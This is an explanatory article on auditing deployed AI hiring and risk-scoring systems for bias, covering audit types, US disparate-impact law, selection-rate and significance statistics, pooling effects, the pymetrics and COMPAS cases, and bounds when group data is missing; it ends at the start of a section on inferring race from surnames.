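# Auditing deployed AI systems for bias: measurement, repeatable testing and limits on access

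## What a bias audit of a system in use examines

A bias audit examines whether an AI system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men or older and younger applicants, and by how much. Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a welfare payment or a tax inspection. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues note in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) that "AI audit" usually means an independent evaluation of a deployed system, meaning one already used on real cases. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, where the problems are best documented and regulators are most active, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi's *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

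### One application, from vendor to recruiter

Suppose a woman of 50 applies online for a job as a sales manager. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Her application has reached screening, where the employer chooses whom to interview and software does much of the sorting.

The vendor, which built the software and licenses it to employers, made two decisions long before the candidate applied. It chose what the model should predict, such as sales revenue, annual review scores or a trait like grit, and which past cases the model should learn from. If the target is review scores, and managers used to underrate women, the model learns to predict the underrating along with the performance. The past cases may come from the employer's own records. Of the 18 vendors whose websites Raghavan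 and colleagues read in April 2019, eight built at least some assessments from the client's data. Thirteen published nothing about validation, meaning evidence that a score is related to how well people do the job. The survey is old, but vendors still have to make both decisions.

The employer then configures the product by setting filters (such as a minimum number of years in sales), choosing keywords, and deciding the minimum score for an interview. A filter for ten unbroken years of experience would count against people who stopped work to raise children, even if the model itself is unbiased.

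When the application arrives, a parser turns the CV into structured fields and a ranking model scores those fields. Suppose the parser misreads employment dates slightly more often on CVs with a career gap, and the error lowers the applicant's score by two points. That hardly matters if the employer interviews half of all applicants, but it may decide whether the applicant gets an interview if the employer interviews only one in fifty. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn about this kind of interaction, in which a parser, a ranker and a threshold can each look unbiased alone and still discriminate together.

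The last step is the recruiter, who sees a ranked list, may override it, and may never scroll to the second page. Small losses at each step multiply, so if women pass each of three successive steps at 90 per cent of the men's rate, their overall pass rate is about 73 per cent of the men's.

The evidence about these steps sits in different places.

| Step | What an auditor would want to see | Who has it, if anyone kept it |
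|---|---|---|
| Training | Prediction target, training data, validation studies, earlier bias tests | Vendor |
| Configuration | Filters, keywords, thresholds and the dates on which they changed | Employer |
| Scoring | The model version in force that day, the applicant's data, the score | Vendor, employer or both |
| Recruiter's decision | Overrides, reasons, the shortlist, later hires | Employer |

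Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that an employer may need for an audit, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the platforms have no obligation to share it. Applicants have the least information of anyone and may not know that software scored them.

### The model and the system around it

The model in this example is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The deployed system also includes the parser, the filters, the threshold and the people who act on the results. The system can therefore discriminate even if an audit finds no bias in the model.

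An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, shows how much of a hiring system lies outside the model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 of the agency's records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency's analysts read an employer's vacancy, translate it into filters and keywords, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and draw up a shortlist by hand. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs in the middle salary range, women reached the shortlist at about 79 per cent of the men's rate. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the records altogether, although that age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. A test of TalentClue's matching software on sample profiles could have found no bias and missed that absence.

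A test before release also differs from an audit in use because the vendor tests only one version of the model on one set of data. After release, the vendor ships updates, employers change their thresholds, and layoffs elsewhere change who applies. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that an employer who sees results worsen often cannot tell whether the applicants or the software changed. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at a single year would have reported a large or small problem depending on the year.

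Early testing is still useful. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, observe that auditors who wait until after deployment may find a fault only once it has done harm. The European Union's AI Act requires checks both before and after deployment for hiring systems, with risk management by the provider and monitoring once the product is on the market. Legislators have postponed the deadline for such high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

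### Who carries out the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation. The organisation's own staff conduct internal, or first-party, audits. Contractors conduct commissioned, or second-party, audits. Auditors who have no contract with the organisation conduct independent, or third-party, audits.

Internal auditors usually have the most access to a system and are well placed to get faults fixed, but they seldom publish their findings. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring model after its own reviewers found that it discriminated against women, and the case is famous partly because such findings rarely become public. Ojewale and colleagues also warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses an internal review to give false assurance.

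Commissioned audits have caused the sharpest disputes over how audits are labelled. The screening company pymetrics hired academic researchers, who examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. Some pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper, and when the company advertised the work as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter. HireVue, a competitor, hired the audit firm ORCAA, which read HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and readers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to see the report.

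Independent auditors can publish what they like, but only about the material they manage to obtain. The news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Not every audit fits one of these categories. Galdón-Clavell describes the Barcelona audit as independent, but it relied on the agency's operational records, and its funding terms limited it to bias and fairness. Readers can judge an audit better by finding out who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication than by trusting its label.

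### What a disparity proves in law

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a recruiter discards women's CVs or an employer sets a filter to exclude them. Disparate impact means using a rule that appears neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

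The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the disparate-impact doctrine, also gives a clear history of it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black workers and applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such requirements even when the employer has no discriminatory intent. In 1978, federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected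 group is a sign of adverse impact, but falling below or above that threshold does not settle whether an employer discriminated.

A gap alone does not settle the matter. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court replied that an imbalance can have many innocent causes, and that plaintiffs must identify the particular practice that produced it. Congress changed other parts of that ruling in 1991 but kept this one. A case now has three steps. Our applicant would have to show that a particular practice, perhaps the score or the threshold, causes a disparate impact. The employer could answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. She could still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an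 equally effective alternative with less impact.

An auditor's ratio helps with the first step but not the other two. Even the first step is hard when several companies have supplied parts of the system and each sees only its own. Title VII does, however, let a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The Barcelona figures are similarly limited because Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. The gap in mid-salary jobs could therefore reflect the platform, the analysts' keywords or judgement, or differences between the candidates. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make a sensible proposal in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. Under it, a strong disparity would require the organisation to explain it or disclose more about the system, but would not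 by itself prove a violation.

The American rules are now in dispute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability regardless of likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. It also concluded that employers need show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that selection procedures are presumptively job-related. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the agencies concerned responded that the opinion conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In October 2026 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would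 not repeal Title VII, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact.

The narrower reading would make detailed evidence more valuable for auditors, because a plaintiff who must prove which practice caused a gap, and that a workable alternative would shrink it, needs far more than a table of selection rates. European equality law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, but Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths.

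### Complexity, missing records and withheld records

An auditor may be unable to find out why the applicant fell short. The term "black box", which people tend to use for every such failure, covers different problems that need different solutions.

A large neural network combines so many learned parameters that, as *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues, even full access to its weights may not reveal what caused a particular output. This complexity limits explanation more than auditing, because an auditor can count who passed and who failed, or change one detail of an application and run it again, without understanding how the model produced its output. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not the system is explainable. Cofone and Strandburg add that the organisation chose the complex model, often for a small gain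 in performance, and can still disclose the system's objectives and training data. The remedies are behavioural tests, tools for interpreting models and, in some cases, a simpler model.

In other cases, the records were never made. Barcelona Activa's analysts did not record the keywords they chose or their reasons for including or excluding a candidate, and the agency did not record whom the search had left out. Because a court cannot order the production of records that do not exist, a duty to log has to be in place beforehand. Sharma and Molamohammadi propose that vendors and employers record the software version behind each screening decision, the settings in force, the date of every update and any manual override.

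Sometimes the record exists but its holder will not release it. TalentClue treats its matching method, its weighting of different signals and any internal fairness evaluations as proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditors could see them. Better interpretability tools would not help. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) makes this point about deliberate secrecy in general. A contract that grants access, a regulator's demand or a court order would help, possibly with disclosure limited to people bound to confidentiality.

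Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which gives the best-known classification of opacity, attributes it to deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. It does not list missing records, which matter more for an audit than technical illiteracy because an auditor can hire an engineer.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether secrecy, complexity or poor record-keeping is obstructing an audit. TalentClue keeps its method private, so Barcelona Activa does not know whether the platform matches exact words or uses a semantic model, and cannot say whether complexity is a problem. Secrecy can also hide poor record-keeping. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep old versions of their models, so a vendor that pleads trade secrecy when an auditor asks for last year's version may not have it. An auditor should therefore get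 a list of the records and model versions that exist before arguing about who may see them.

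## Measuring disparities in recorded decisions

Auditors can measure a disparity without seeing the model if they have a list of decisions that shows which job each person applied for, which group the person belongs to and whether the person passed. Many lists leave out race or sex, and auditors must then estimate it first.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome, such as an interview. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

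$$s_g = \frac{\text{applicants from group } g \text{ who pass}}{\text{all applicants from group } g} \qquad\qquad r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{top}}}$$

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and the screening software passes 60 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.50, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

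Auditors can also subtract one rate from the other to get the statistical parity difference, which is 30 percentage points in job 1. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses both this difference and the ratio. The two measures can give very different impressions. If an employer passes 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.50 but the difference is only 1 percentage point. If it passes 98 per cent and 90 per cent, the ratio is 0.92, but the employer rejects the less favoured group five times as often. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying rates and the number of applicants.

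The Uniform Guidelines from the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, set out exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. A gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A gap that breaks the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

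The guidelines are losing official support. Following the Office of Legal Counsel opinion, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule removing them from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC also plans to end its annual EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. Disparities can still be calculated the same way, but these changes may leave outsiders with less data to work with.

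### Size and statistical significance

A gap can arise by chance, especially when few people apply. The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same chance of passing, and estimates that shared chance, $\hat{p}$, by combining them. It then expresses the observed gap in standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. With $n$ as the number of applicants in each group:

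$$\hat{p} = \frac{s_{\text{top}}\,n_{\text{top}} + s_g\,n_g}{n_{\text{top}} + n_g} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{top}}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

In job 1, 90 of the 200 applicants passed, so $\hat{p}$ is 0.45 and the standard error is about 0.070. The gap of 0.30 is about 4.3 standard errors, so z is about 4.3. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because a gap that large in either direction would occur only 5 per cent of the time if the groups had the same chance of passing.

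The ratio and the z-test measure different things, and either can mislead on its own. If only ten people from each group had applied for job 1, and six white and three Black applicants had passed, the impact ratio would still be 0.50, but z would fall to about 1.3, well within the range of chance. If 100,000 people from each group applied for another job, and 50 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of the other passed, z would be about 4.5, slightly higher than in job 1, but the ratio would be 0.98 and few people would call the difference substantial.

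*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions. In one hiring test, a Sonnet model selected 50.0 per cent of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6 per cent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. This was the only one of 34 comparisons to fall below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, and it was based on 24 invented profiles. The paper treats the ratio as a screening statistic because the rule ignores sampling error, and small samples can easily produce a ratio below 0.8 by chance.

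*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of recorded screening decisions, counted a gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. It excluded jobs with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

If a job has 15 white and 15 Black applicants, and about half of all applicants pass, the gap in pass rates has to reach roughly 36 percentage points before the z-test detects it. A finding of "no adverse impact" for such a job is therefore almost no evidence that a disparity is absent. Groups are even smaller when an auditor looks at a subgroup such as Black women over 40. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends choosing the test by group size, with a test related to the z-test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. The same approach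 gives the smallest disparity that the data could have detected, and auditors would do well to report that figure beside every negative result.

### Testing many jobs at once

An auditor who tests every job in a vendor's records will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. If the vendor's system treated two groups identically in 1,000 jobs, a test at the 5 per cent level would still flag about 50 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs.

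The auditor first converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had the same chance of passing, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ jobs and a tolerated false-alarm share of 5 per cent, the auditor looks for the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags the $k$ jobs with the smallest p-values. Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The value 0.028 is below its cut-off of 0.03, while 0.045 is above its cut-off of 0.04, so the auditor flags three jobs. Without the correction it would have been four.

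This correction suits a survey of a whole vendor better than a complaint about one job, since a person turned down for one job has only one gap to test. Bommasani and colleagues accept that uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. But if someone found a gap by searching a thousand jobs for the worst one, the employer's statistician is likely to point that out.

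### How pooling hides disparities

Merging all the jobs into one table avoids small samples and multiple tests, but it can hide disparities within individual jobs. Suppose the same vendor also screens for job 2, where 40 of 100 white applicants and 65 of 100 Black applicants pass.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio of the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
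| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Each job shows a large and significant disparity, one against Black applicants and the other against white applicants. Pooling the two jobs gives selection rates of 0.50 and 0.475, so the vendor appears to treat both groups almost equally. But a Black applicant for job 1 does not benefit from the high pass rate for Black applicants in the other job.

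Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose a screening model passes 80 per cent of applicants for job A and 20 per cent of applicants for job B, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose job A and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose job B, and the rest choose the other job, then 68 white and 32 Black applicants pass overall. The pooled ratio of Black to white pass rates is 0.47, entirely because the two groups applied for the jobs in different proportions. That difference may deserve attention in its own right, since perhaps the employer advertised job A in fewer places, but it is not evidence against the screening model.

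The steps of a hiring process can offset one another in the same way. If software passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.60. If the recruiter then picks ten of those men and nine of those women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.90. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC would usually take no action over the software in such a case, a policy known as the "bottom line". But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test along the way. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each step and for the whole process.

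For jobs with too few applicants to test, the guidelines let the employer look at a longer period, or at results from elsewhere if the employer there used the same procedure in the same manner under similar circumstances. This pooling is much narrower than in New York City's official example of a bias audit, which appears to add up roughly everything a vendor has ever scored.

### Adverse impact in the pymetrics records

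The pymetrics study shows how much pooling can matter. Pymetrics, which commissioned the audit that drew the open letter from researchers, asks applicants to play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

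Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Over the whole dataset, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives 0.90. The paper instead averages across positions, which gives a lower ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants. Every group clears the threshold on either calculation, and pymetrics researchers had earlier reached the same reassuring result with pooled data.

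The results were different when measured position by position. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 82, or 10.62 per cent, showed adverse impact against them. Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.32 per cent of the tested positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74 per cent of their applications. For white applicants, under half a per cent of the tested positions showed adverse impact.

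Without the correction for multiple testing, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6 per cent of those tested. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how widespread adverse impact is, while the uncorrected figure is closer to what an investigator would see when looking at one employer at a time.

Grouping the positions by occupation again hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, 16.7 per cent of tested positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction, but the ratio for the whole occupation was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold. Only architecture and engineering, with eight tested positions for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants, fell below 0.8 as a group.

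Sex made little difference on its own, with adverse impact against women in 1.75 per cent of tested positions. Adverse impact against Black women appeared in 8.48 per cent, and those positions received almost 44 per cent of Black women's applications. The method may explain some of that increase. When an auditor compares more and smaller groups, the highest selection rate is more likely to be high by chance, which lowers the ratio for every other group.

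These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before release and the games do not openly involve race or sex. One possible reason is that job applicants differ from the people whose data the company used to test the model.

Selection rates also count each application as if it came from a different person. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have been rejected by all four. A more careful calculation by Bommasani and colleagues, using each position's own rejection rate, also found more of these blanket rejections than chance would produce. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications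 to 108 large US companies. Blanket rejection can happen to people of any group, so an impact ratio does not measure it. The team had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of all applicants to learn whether applying more widely would help people avoid blanket rejection.

The study has several limitations. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predict performance, so they could not tell whether a model with less adverse impact would have served the employer equally well. They also did not know whom the employers interviewed or hired. They assumed that a person without a recommendation was very likely rejected, which is plausible when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average. But some clients saw finer bands than "recommend" and "do not recommend" and may have used them differently. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state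 their race. The applicants came from many countries, with London the most common city, so US legal standards would not govern all of these decisions. The records come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based method, and the rate of adverse impact among companies that rank CVs could be higher or lower.

### Error rates and calibration

A selection rate measures what share of a group passed, but not whether the right people passed. An auditor who knows how each person would have performed in the job can make several other comparisons.

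The true positive rate is the share of good performers whom the system passes, and the false negative rate is the share whom it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of poor performers whom it passes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* compares groups by the equal opportunity difference, which is the true positive rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the privileged group. If a system passes 60 per cent of good performers among women and 80 per cent among men, the difference is −20 percentage points.

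A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score succeed equally often, whichever group they belong to. If 70 per cent of men who score 8 turn out to be good salespeople, but 85 per cent of women who score 8 do, the score underrates women.

The classic dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting reoffending. In May 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years, counting medium and high scores as predictions that they would reoffend.

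| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly but used different measures. ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant much the same thing for both groups, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants who received it were later rearrested. A judge could therefore draw roughly the same conclusion from the label regardless of the defendant's race.

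The conflict comes from the base rates, in the top row of the table. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B will be rearrested. A score flags 60 per cent of the future arrestees in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group are later rearrested. It must then flag 50 people in group A, of whom 30 are rearrested and 20 are not, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 are rearrested and 8 are not. The false positive rate is therefore 40 per cent in group A (20 of the 50 people who are not rearrested) and 10 per cent in group B (8 of the 80).

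The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed this as an identity in 2017. Let $p$ be the group's base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never wrongly flags anyone or never correctly flags anyone. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups among people who will be rearrested, and also among people who will not, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

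Later theorems showed that no improvement to COMPAS short of perfect prediction could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe while the recorded base rates differed. They do not establish which measure a court should care about. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that equalising false positive rates in Broward County would require holding Black and white defendants to different risk thresholds, which raises legal problems. Calibration is not sufficient either, because a lender that judged everyone by the average default rate of their postcode could have a perfectly calibrated score and still turn away many creditworthy people from poor districts.

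The Broward figures record arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that part.

An auditor of hiring systems should decide which error matters before calculating anything. False negatives are mainly what harm applicants, so the true positive rate is the natural measure of fairness to them. An employer who wants to know whether a score of 8 means the same thing for everyone needs to check calibration.

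### When nobody knows how rejected people would have done

All these measures require the true outcome for everyone. Hiring records rarely contain it, because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for jobs, and the employer hires 40 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants. Of those hired, 30 white and 15 Black employees do well, a success rate of 75 per cent in both groups. The employer can't tell from this whether its screening is equally accurate for both groups, because that also depends on how the rejected applicants would have done. If 12 of the 60 rejected white applicants and 5 of the 80 rejected Black applicants would have done well, the true positive rates (the share of applicants capable of doing well who were hired) are similar, at 30 out of 42 (71 per cent) and 15 out of 20 (75 per cent).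 But if 40 of the rejected Black applicants would have done well, the rate for Black applicants is only 15 out of 55 (27 per cent). The employer's records are the same in both cases, and without further assumptions it can conclude from them only that the rate for Black applicants is between 16 and 100 per cent.

The same gap exists wherever a decision prevents the outcome from being observed. A bank does not find out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and a court does not find out whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Bommasani and colleagues had no performance data even for the people pymetrics recommended, so they could report selection rates but not error rates.

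An employer can learn more about how rejected applicants would have performed by interviewing or hiring a small random sample of those below the threshold. This gives the best evidence, but it costs money and requires the employer's consent. If chance determines whether applicants get a strict or a lenient recruiter, the auditor can look at how the extra people hired by the lenient recruiters perform. An auditor can also compare employees who only just passed the threshold. If the Black employees in this group do better than the white employees, the system was probably holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Averages over all employees are less useful, because a group with many outstanding applicants will have a high average even when everyone is held to the same standard.

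The outcome that the employer does record may also be wrong. If managers underrate women, an audit based on their ratings will classify the rejection of a capable woman as correct.

### Controlling for qualifications

When performance data are missing, auditors often compare applicants with similar qualifications instead. They may match people on education and experience, or use a regression to estimate the gap that remains when such factors are held constant. This can make the result more or less accurate, depending on the factors they choose.

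Comparing applicants with similar qualifications can reveal a disparity even when overall selection rates are equal. Suppose that 80 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men who apply have a relevant degree. The system passes 70 per cent of the women with a degree and 20 per cent of those without, so 60 women pass. It passes 80 per cent of the men with a degree and 40 per cent of those without, so 60 men pass. The impact ratio is 1, but women pass at a lower rate than men at both levels of education. The overall rates are equal only because more of the women have degrees.

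Ferrara proposes a test for this leftover disparity in rankings when the auditor cannot see how the model works. The test removes whatever the known qualifications can explain, including nonlinear effects, from both the ranking and the group label, then checks whether the remainders are related. If they are, the ranking depends on group membership in a way those qualifications do not explain.

Controls can also conceal a disparity. In the earlier sales-manager example, suppose 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women meet the requirement of ten unbroken years of experience, and the system passes three-quarters of those who do and nobody else. Then 60 men and 30 women pass, a ratio of 0.50. If the auditor compares only people with the same unbroken experience, men and women pass at identical rates, even though the requirement produced the gap. By controlling for it, the auditor has assumed that the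 requirement is legitimate, which the employer should have to prove. Controlling for managers' ratings or the vendor's own score causes the same problem.

The choice of controls is partly a legal judgement. Bommasani and colleagues note that US enforcers can open an investigation on evidence of adverse impact without first showing that the rejected applicants were qualified. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading, a plaintiff would have to rule out external causes from the first pleading onwards. A defendant could then attribute almost any raw disparity to differences in education or experience, and the plaintiff would need records of both for every applicant. An auditor is safest publishing the unadjusted gap first, then showing how it changes as each control is added and explaining why the job requires the qualification being controlled for.

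## Measuring disparities when group membership is unknown

Many deployers have no record, or only a partial record, of applicants' race, sex, age or disability. An auditor can then work out how large or small the disparity could be, or estimate people's race from their names and addresses.

### Why deployers lack the data

Group membership is sometimes unknown because the law forbids asking about it. US lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. Mortgages are an exception, so a regulator can compare approval rates by race for home loans but not for car loans. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers, with few exceptions, from asking about disabilities before making a job offer.

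Applicants may also refuse to answer. About 60 per cent of pymetrics applicants did not state their race, and missing answers weaken New York City's published audits. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that US health plans do not know the race of most of their members, partly because the data is expensive to collect and people fear that their answers will be used against them.

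Other deployers choose not to ask people which groups they belong to. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or obtain it from other agencies. An employer may leave age off its application form so that a rejected applicant cannot cite the question as evidence of discrimination.

Some officials think having the data is itself a risk. Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* reports that Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, defended its plan to end the EEO-1 report by arguing that figures on race and sex may lead employers to discriminate to correct apparent imbalances. The EEO-1 covers employees, not applicants, and DirectEmployers (2026) notes that Title VII and state rules may still require employers to keep their own records.

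### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer. It selects 200 of the 400 applicants who say they belong to group A, and 90 of the 200 who say they belong to group B. The selection rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.90. The other 400 applicants do not state their group, and the employer selects 160 of them. An auditor who drops those 400 people will report 0.90, but the true ratio may be very different.

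If everyone belongs to A or B, the lowest possible ratio arises when all 160 of the selected unknown applicants belong to A and all 240 of the rejected ones belong to B. The highest arises when it is the other way round:

$$r_{\min} = \frac{90/(200+240)}{(200+160)/(400+160)} \approx 0.32 \qquad\qquad r_{\max} = \frac{(90+160)/(200+160)}{200/(400+240)} \approx 2.2$$

The employer may have selected A at three times the rate of B, or B at more than twice the rate of A. These worst-case bounds hold regardless of why people withheld their group.

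More information narrows the range. If a follow-up survey shows that 300 of the 400 unknown applicants belong to A and 100 to B, then B can account for at most 100 of the 160 selections and at most 100 of the 240 rejections. The auditor might also assume that the selection rates of A and B among the unknown applicants differ by no more than 20 percentage points.

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 400 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
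|---|---|---|
| They all belong to A or B | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 300 belong to A and 100 to B | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| The same, and their selection rates differ by at most 20 points | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| The same, and their selection rates are equal | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The whole range is above the four-fifths threshold with the 20-point limit, but with a 25-point limit the lowest ratio would be 0.77 and the auditor could no longer rule out a breach. An auditor should therefore publish the assumed limit with the range and explain why they chose it.

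This example does not fit well with the common assumption that people who withhold their group are selected at the same rate as members of the same group who state it. If that assumption held, the employer should have selected 45 to 50 per cent of the applicants whose group is unknown, or 180 to 200 people. It selected 160. Chance could explain some of the shortfall, but perhaps people who skip optional questions also submit weaker applications.

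### Inferring race from a surname and an address

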